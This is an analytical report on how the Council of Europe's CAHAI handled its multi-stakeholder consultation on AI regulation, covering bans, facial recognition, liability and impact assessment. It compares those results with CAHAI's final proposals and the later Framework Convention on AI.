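The drafters' count of the word "surveillance" is a poor guide to how each sector voted on the ban, because EDRi alone used the word at least fifteen times, more than all companies combined. A breakdown of votes by sector would be much better evidence, but the drafters did not publish one.

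A majority of respondents (53%) supported the ban, and among those with an opinion, supporters outnumbered opponents by more than two to one. The Outreach Group called the ban "polarising" and said that there was "no clear majority in favour or against". The majority was fragile, because without fourteen of its supporters the share would have been exactly half, and a few active networks or ministries could easily account for that many. The group was right not to treat the 53% as a mandate, but its wording obscures how far supporters outnumbered opponents.

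"Polarising" is also an exaggeration. More than half of respondents (145) chose one of the three middle answers, and only 23 completely rejected a ban, although the drafters wrote that some positions left "no possibility of reconciliation".

The Outreach Group found "a high consensus" on human oversight and strong safeguards for facial recognition, which is consistent with the 82% who wanted a human to check results before they affect someone's freedom. But at least 91 of the 260 respondents must have supported both the ban and the human check, because the two totals add up to 351. Many of those who agreed on safeguards probably saw them as a minimum in case a ban failed.

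### Who should be liable

When CAHAI asked whether the framework should include a specific liability regime for AI, about 157 respondents (60%) said yes, 23 (9%) said no and 78 (30%) had no opinion. Liability rules determine who must compensate people harmed by an AI system. Respondents explained that assigning liability can be difficult with deep learning, because a system may cause damage even when its design, operation and data have no identifiable defect.

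One proposal combined fault-based liability with strict liability, under which an injured person does not have to prove fault. Other respondents wanted to divide responsibility according to how an organisation uses the system. A person who makes the final decision with the system's help would be liable, while those who selected and deployed the system would be liable if it acts on its own analysis. Some wanted liability to extend to certifiers and to users who misuse a system, and one company suggested a European fund to compensate victims quickly. Respondents again demanded that developers and deployers prove their systems harmless, and the Outreach Group noted how often they did so.

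France opposed including a liability regime in the framework. It doubted that a single regime could work in an instrument covering many fields, though it accepted that the liability of producers and users raised real questions. Microsoft was also opposed but gave no reasons. Other sceptics preferred to adapt existing liability rules.

The Istanbul Bar Association answered yes and proposed strict liability for high-risk systems, with the main responsibility on the operator and a duty on developers to inform users. But it thought defining an exact regime was outside CAHAI's task and suggested including only principles. In practice, this is close to France's position. The 60% who answered yes may therefore include many who wanted the instrument to address liability but not to regulate it in detail. The large share of respondents without an opinion is another reason to interpret the figure cautiously.

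### Stricter rules for public bodies

Respondents were less united on whether public bodies should meet higher transparency standards than private ones: 174 agreed (67%), 68 disagreed and 17 had no opinion. On a similar question, 73% agreed that people should have better access to remedies in justice than in consumer protection.

The argument for holding public bodies to stricter standards is that officials exercise power on the public's behalf and owe it an explanation. France fully agreed, but wanted to keep criminal investigations and intelligence work confidential. This confidentiality would limit transparency in some of the areas where respondents saw the greatest danger.

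EDRi's submission argues well against a sharp distinction between governments and companies. Private companies supply many of the systems that governments use, and social media platforms have become public spaces in practice, so both raise questions of democratic oversight. A lower standard for companies could leave important decisions hidden from public scrutiny.

The 68 who disagreed with the statement may have wanted companies to meet the same high standard as public bodies, or public bodies to face no special burden. CAHAI's question doesn't distinguish between these opposite views. But since 82% wanted authorities to have access to the code of both public and private systems, many of the 68 probably wanted strict rules for everyone.

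## What CAHAI's final proposals took from the consultation

CAHAI adopted its final proposals unanimously at its last plenary, from 30 November to 2 December 2021, and sent them to the Committee of Ministers. The Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), the version that went to the ministers, has 62 paragraphs. In the second paragraph, CAHAI wrote that its two drafting groups had worked "while taking into account the outcomes of the multi-stakeholder consultation". It did not mention those outcomes again or link any recommendation to a particular result.

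### How the results reached the drafters

The analysis was a non-binding aid for the drafters. When the Outreach Group reviewed it on 22 and 23 June, co-chair Andrey Neznamov said that CAHAI and the ministers could decide whether to use the findings. The July plenary, however, took note of the analysis and instructed both the Legal Frameworks Group and the Policy Development Group to take the results into account, according to the Council of Europe's report.

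The consultation documents were to be on the Legal Frameworks Group's September agenda, according to the Council of Europe's *Rapport de réunion* (2021) on the group's early summer meeting. The Policy Development Group was to examine the results in October, according to the Council of Europe's report of the June meeting.

The consultation was not on the autumn agenda of either the Legal Frameworks Group or the Policy Development Group. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021) on the Legal Frameworks Group's September session does not mention the results. Its entry for the agenda item on the July plenary reads only "See above", and the text above concerns the plenary's comments on the group's own work. The results are also missing from the Council of Europe's report of the Policy Development Group's October meeting and from its *Meeting Report* (2021) on the Legal Frameworks Group's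 final session in November.

The drafters may still have used the consultation answers. The meeting reports are short summaries, CAHAI restricted access to the drafts, and at its last plenary it decided not to publish the working groups' material, according to the Council of Europe's record of that meeting. The secretariat helped write the analysis of the answers and prepared the drafts of the proposals, so it could have drawn on the answers without anyone discussing them in a meeting.

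Some respondents' arguments could have reached the drafters directly, without relying on the survey analysis. Francesca Fanucci, the ECNL legal adviser, represented the Conference of INGOs at all three autumn meetings. In July, CAHAI admitted two survey respondents, the Istanbul Bar Association and Global Partners Digital, as observers.

### Choices that came before the analysis

CAHAI was leaning towards binding law well before it had any consultation results. Its feasibility study had already included binding instruments, and the Council of Europe's foreign ministers discussed the matter in Hamburg on 21 May 2021. Officials later described the ministers' position in different ways. Ten days after the session, CAHAI's chair, Gregor Strojin, told the Legal Frameworks Group that the ministers had reaffirmed that the organisation could begin work on a binding instrument. In June he told the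 Outreach Group that, "while keeping an open mind", they were now working towards one. In September Jan Kleijssen, a Council of Europe director, said they had decided to give priority to a legal framework, "possibly" in binding form.

A binding instrument was at least the leading option almost four weeks before the secretariat finished the draft analysis. But the September wording is the most cautious, and it does not show that the ministers had already committed themselves to a treaty.

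Much of the content was also being developed before the survey analysis was ready. On 31 May and 1 June, the Legal Frameworks Group examined a set of "model provisions", a mock-up of a legal instrument that the secretariat had assembled from the work of five subgroups. Most delegations were satisfied with it, and the Council of Europe's report describes it as already containing the main elements of a possible framework. At the same meeting, the secretariat told members how many institutions of each type had answered the survey, but it was still compiling and analysing the responses.

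Two further subgroups presented papers on "red lines" (uses of AI that states should prohibit) and on compliance. Delegations disagreed about social scoring. Some listed it among the uses to ban or suspend, while others argued that it could have benefits and that a risk assessment should weigh them. The group agreed that the framework should cover civil liability but not criminal liability. The Policy Development Group had meanwhile begun work on impact assessment.

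The survey could still have changed how CAHAI settled these matters, so the passages that changed after July are the best places to look for its influence.

### The proposals compared with the answers

| Point | What respondents favoured | CAHAI's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Form of instrument | Binding law at all three levels of risk | Match |
| Definition | A simple, neutral definition (48.5%) | Broad match |
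| Bans and moratoria | A ban on systems proven to violate rights (55%) | Weaker |
| Facial recognition and social scoring | No facial recognition in public spaces (53%), no social scoring by public institutions (78%) | Weaker |
| Notice and human review | Notice of AI decisions (93%), human review on demand (85%) | Match on notice, weaker on review |
| Impact assessment | A place in a binding instrument (79%) | Partial match |
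| Oversight bodies | Public oversight in member states (85%) | Slightly weaker |
| Liability | A specific regime for AI (60%) | Left open |

CAHAI recommended a "legally binding transversal instrument", meaning a treaty covering all sectors, which other binding or non-binding texts could supplement. The treaty would apply to both public bodies and private companies. Basic requirements such as transparency would cover every AI system, and stricter ones would depend on risk. In the public sector, CAHAI wanted the treaty to focus on law enforcement, justice and public administration. Many respondents had chosen each of these areas when asked where a binding instrument was needed. CAHAI did not decide whether the treaty should cover national security, which respondents had ranked joint third among the most dangerous areas.

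CAHAI rejected the option of having no definition of AI, but it did not write one itself. It asked for a definition precise enough for legal use but "sufficiently abstract to remain valid despite future technological developments". Supporters of a neutral definition had argued much the same, though this is also common advice for drafting treaties about technology. CAHAI also wanted the wording to be compatible with other instruments on AI. It dropped the questionnaire's example about reproducing human cognitive abilities, which EDRi and France had criticised.

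**Bans and moratoria.** CAHAI wrote that the treaty should provide for the "possibility" of a ban or moratorium when a system poses an unacceptable risk. States should consider one only if they have established that risk objectively and no other feasible measure would work equally well. They should also have procedures for lifting a ban once the risk has fallen far enough. For research and development, CAHAI said only that the possibility of a ban "should also be considered", after some members of the Legal Frameworks Group had objected to covering research at all.

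This resembles France's answer to the survey, which put correction before withdrawal. The analysis had highlighted that answer, so the survey may have helped to spread the idea. But the idea could also have come from France's own representative in the Legal Frameworks Group, or from the delegations that argued on 31 May that mitigation could be enough even when the risk was extreme. CAHAI left out the strictest part of the French proposal, an outright ban on systems whose purpose violates human rights.

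**Facial recognition and social scoring.** In September, the Legal Frameworks Group agreed that the text should not give concrete examples of systems that states might ban, but in November it added two. The first was the use of biometrics to identify or categorise people or to infer their characteristics or emotions, especially where this leads to mass surveillance. The second was social scoring that determines access to essential services.

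Together, these examples cover the three systems that worried respondents most. No other late change brought the text so close to the survey. However, the Council of Europe's report explains the examples as general illustrations on which the group could agree. The European Commission had also proposed restrictions on social scoring and biometric identification in April, so the drafters did not need the survey to think of them.

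The passage is also much weaker than respondents wanted. CAHAI wrote only that such systems "may require particular attention", and it allowed for "possible legitimate exceptions". It did not name facial recognition.

CAHAI proposed giving people the right to know when AI plays a part in a decision affecting their legal rights or other significant interests, and when they are dealing with an AI system instead of a person. It also proposed a right to choose contact with a human, which is close to the right to refuse AI that some respondents asked for in the open answers. National law could limit these rights where necessary and proportionate.

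CAHAI made the right to have a human review a decision mandatory only in the public sector, and even there "competing legitimate overriding grounds" could exclude it. A person refused a loan by a bank's software could ask to deal with a member of staff, but would not clearly be entitled to a new decision. CAHAI also left out a separate guarantee that a human judge would review AI decisions in court, although respondents had overwhelmingly supported one. Courts would instead be covered by the general rule for the public sector, including its exception.

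Respondents wanted a meaningful explanation of how an algorithm reached its output. For the public sector, CAHAI proposed "meaningful information" about the role AI played, which is easier to provide than an explanation but less useful to someone who wants to contest the result. CAHAI also recommended a general provision on explainability but did not specify what an individual could demand.

CAHAI separated the duty to assess an AI system's impact from the method for doing so. In November, the Legal Frameworks Group agreed that the legal instrument should include impact assessment but need not include the specific model, known as HUDERIA. The final wording is less clear about whether the assessment belongs in the instrument, because CAHAI called it an element of "the overall legal framework", which also includes non-binding texts. CAHAI described the model as non-binding.

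Under the proposals, every AI system would go through an initial review. A full assessment would be compulsory only if there were clear and objective signs of risk. Assessors would then identify the risks, judge how likely and severe the effects were, examine who was responsible for dealing with them, and choose measures to reduce them. They would repeat the work if the system changed substantially. They would leave until later the question of whether a legitimate interest could justify using the system, and would not weigh benefits against harms at this stage.

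The requirements for impact assessments are substantive, and in October most of the Policy Development Group rejected a proposal to let each state define the elements of an assessment. But CAHAI's proposals on other compliance mechanisms bear little relation to the survey results. CAHAI recommended a separate treaty provision encouraging states to set up regulatory sandboxes, although these were the respondents' last choice. Most respondents wanted binding audits, yet on audits the proposed treaty provisions include only a general requirement that systems be auditable. Elsewhere CAHAI listed audits as one of several mechanisms that could accompany impact assessments in domestic or international law.

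CAHAI wrote that provisions on independent national supervisory authorities, with enough staff and resources, "should be considered for inclusion". In September, the Legal Frameworks Group had changed the "establishment" of such authorities to their "designation", because suitable bodies might already exist. The final text allows both. In November, the group also removed a qualification that would have limited the authorities to "functional" independence.

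CAHAI's proposals for international mechanisms were weaker. The Legal Frameworks Group decided that a committee of the states that join the treaty should "support" its implementation instead of "oversee" it, because the committee's powers were still undecided. Respondents had favoured monitoring national AI laws and creating an observatory, but CAHAI proposed neither, at least not in those terms.

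CAHAI also left out the survey's most popular statement, on a duty to report flaws that could violate rights. The nearest provision protects whistle-blowers but does not oblige companies to report flaws themselves.

After the consultation, CAHAI moved away from the majority of respondents on liability. Before the responses had been analysed, the Legal Frameworks Group had agreed that the framework should cover civil liability. At the July plenary, some delegations considered it a matter for national law, while others wanted common rules. In September, some members of the group called for a reversed burden of proof, as many respondents had, but others opposed it. The group decided that it was too early to settle the matter.

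CAHAI's final position was that national law would generally cover liability for AI, but that it would be "useful to examine the issue in more detail". This was much less than the specific liability regime most respondents had supported, and closer to France's view.

### Influence and agreement

CAHAI said it took the consultation results into account, which is evidence that they had some influence. But none of the meeting reports connects a particular provision with the survey, and agreement between the proposals and the responses proves little by itself. CAHAI wrote the questionnaire after completing its feasibility study, so respondents were often reacting to ideas it already held. For example, CAHAI asked respondents about certification, audits, sandboxes and monitoring, but in the final proposals it credited that list to the feasibility study.

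Most respondents wanted AI systems to respect environmental standards, and in November the Legal Frameworks Group added a reference to sustainability. The survey may not have prompted this addition, however. Strojin had urged the group to consider the subject because of the COP26 climate negotiations, then under way in Glasgow, and Kleijssen had also asked for it.

The examples of biometrics and social scoring are the most plausible case of the survey influencing a specific passage, because the group added them after the analysis and they closely match the answers. On binding law, the survey probably did no more than strengthen a choice that CAHAI was already making. Delegations could have cited it against claims that companies and public bodies did not want regulation, but no meeting report records anyone doing so.

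On 7 September 2021, two weeks before the first of the autumn meetings, ECNL published its summary of the survey under a title that ended "will states listen?" It expected the results to inform the Legal Frameworks Group's work. States did agree on several things ECNL wanted, including a binding instrument, minimum safeguards for all AI systems and the involvement of affected people in impact assessments. They did not accept a ban without exceptions on systems that violate human rights. When respondents wanted measures that would restrict governments themselves, CAHAI usually added exceptions or postponed the decision.

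### What survived in the Framework Convention

Russia was the most persistent objector in the autumn. It reserved its position on the passages about red lines, sustainability and supervisory authorities, among others, and told the secretariat after the October meeting that it could not approve the chapter on impact assessment. It still joined the unanimous vote in December, but stated that this chapter and the one on the public sector should be read in line with the rest of the paper. On 16 March 2022, about three weeks after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Committee of Ministers ended Russia's membership of the Council of Europe. CAHAI's successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, first met that April and negotiated the treaty without Russia.

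The Framework Convention is binding, as CAHAI had recommended, but its rules for private companies are looser than those for public authorities. CAHAI had wanted the instrument to apply to both alike, and most respondents had considered self-regulation insufficient. The treaty's rules apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each state must address the risks, but it can choose between applying the treaty's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare its choice. The second option gives it wide discretion over how to address the risks.

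The treaty also resolved the national security question in favour of governments. States do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law.

The provision on bans became weaker too. Article 16 requires each state to assess whether it needs a ban, a moratorium or other measures for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A state can therefore comply by considering a ban and deciding against it. The article also omits biometrics and social scoring, the examples that the Legal Frameworks Group added in November 2021.

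The same article goes further on impact assessment. It obliges states to adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, so the basic duty is legally binding, as most respondents had wanted. But the HUDERIA method, which the new committee adopted in November 2024, remains voluntary.

The treaty reflects the other points to varying degrees. It defines AI systems broadly, in terms closely aligned with the OECD's, and requires states to set up or designate independent oversight mechanisms. It provides for telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, where the context makes this appropriate, and for giving them enough information to contest certain decisions. But it does not include a general right to human review or a specific liability regime.

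The treaty gained ten signatories on its opening day, 5 September 2024: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Canada, Japan and Switzerland had also signed by the end of March 2025. A signature alone does not bind a state to the treaty's obligations. The treaty can enter into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it and a further three months have passed.
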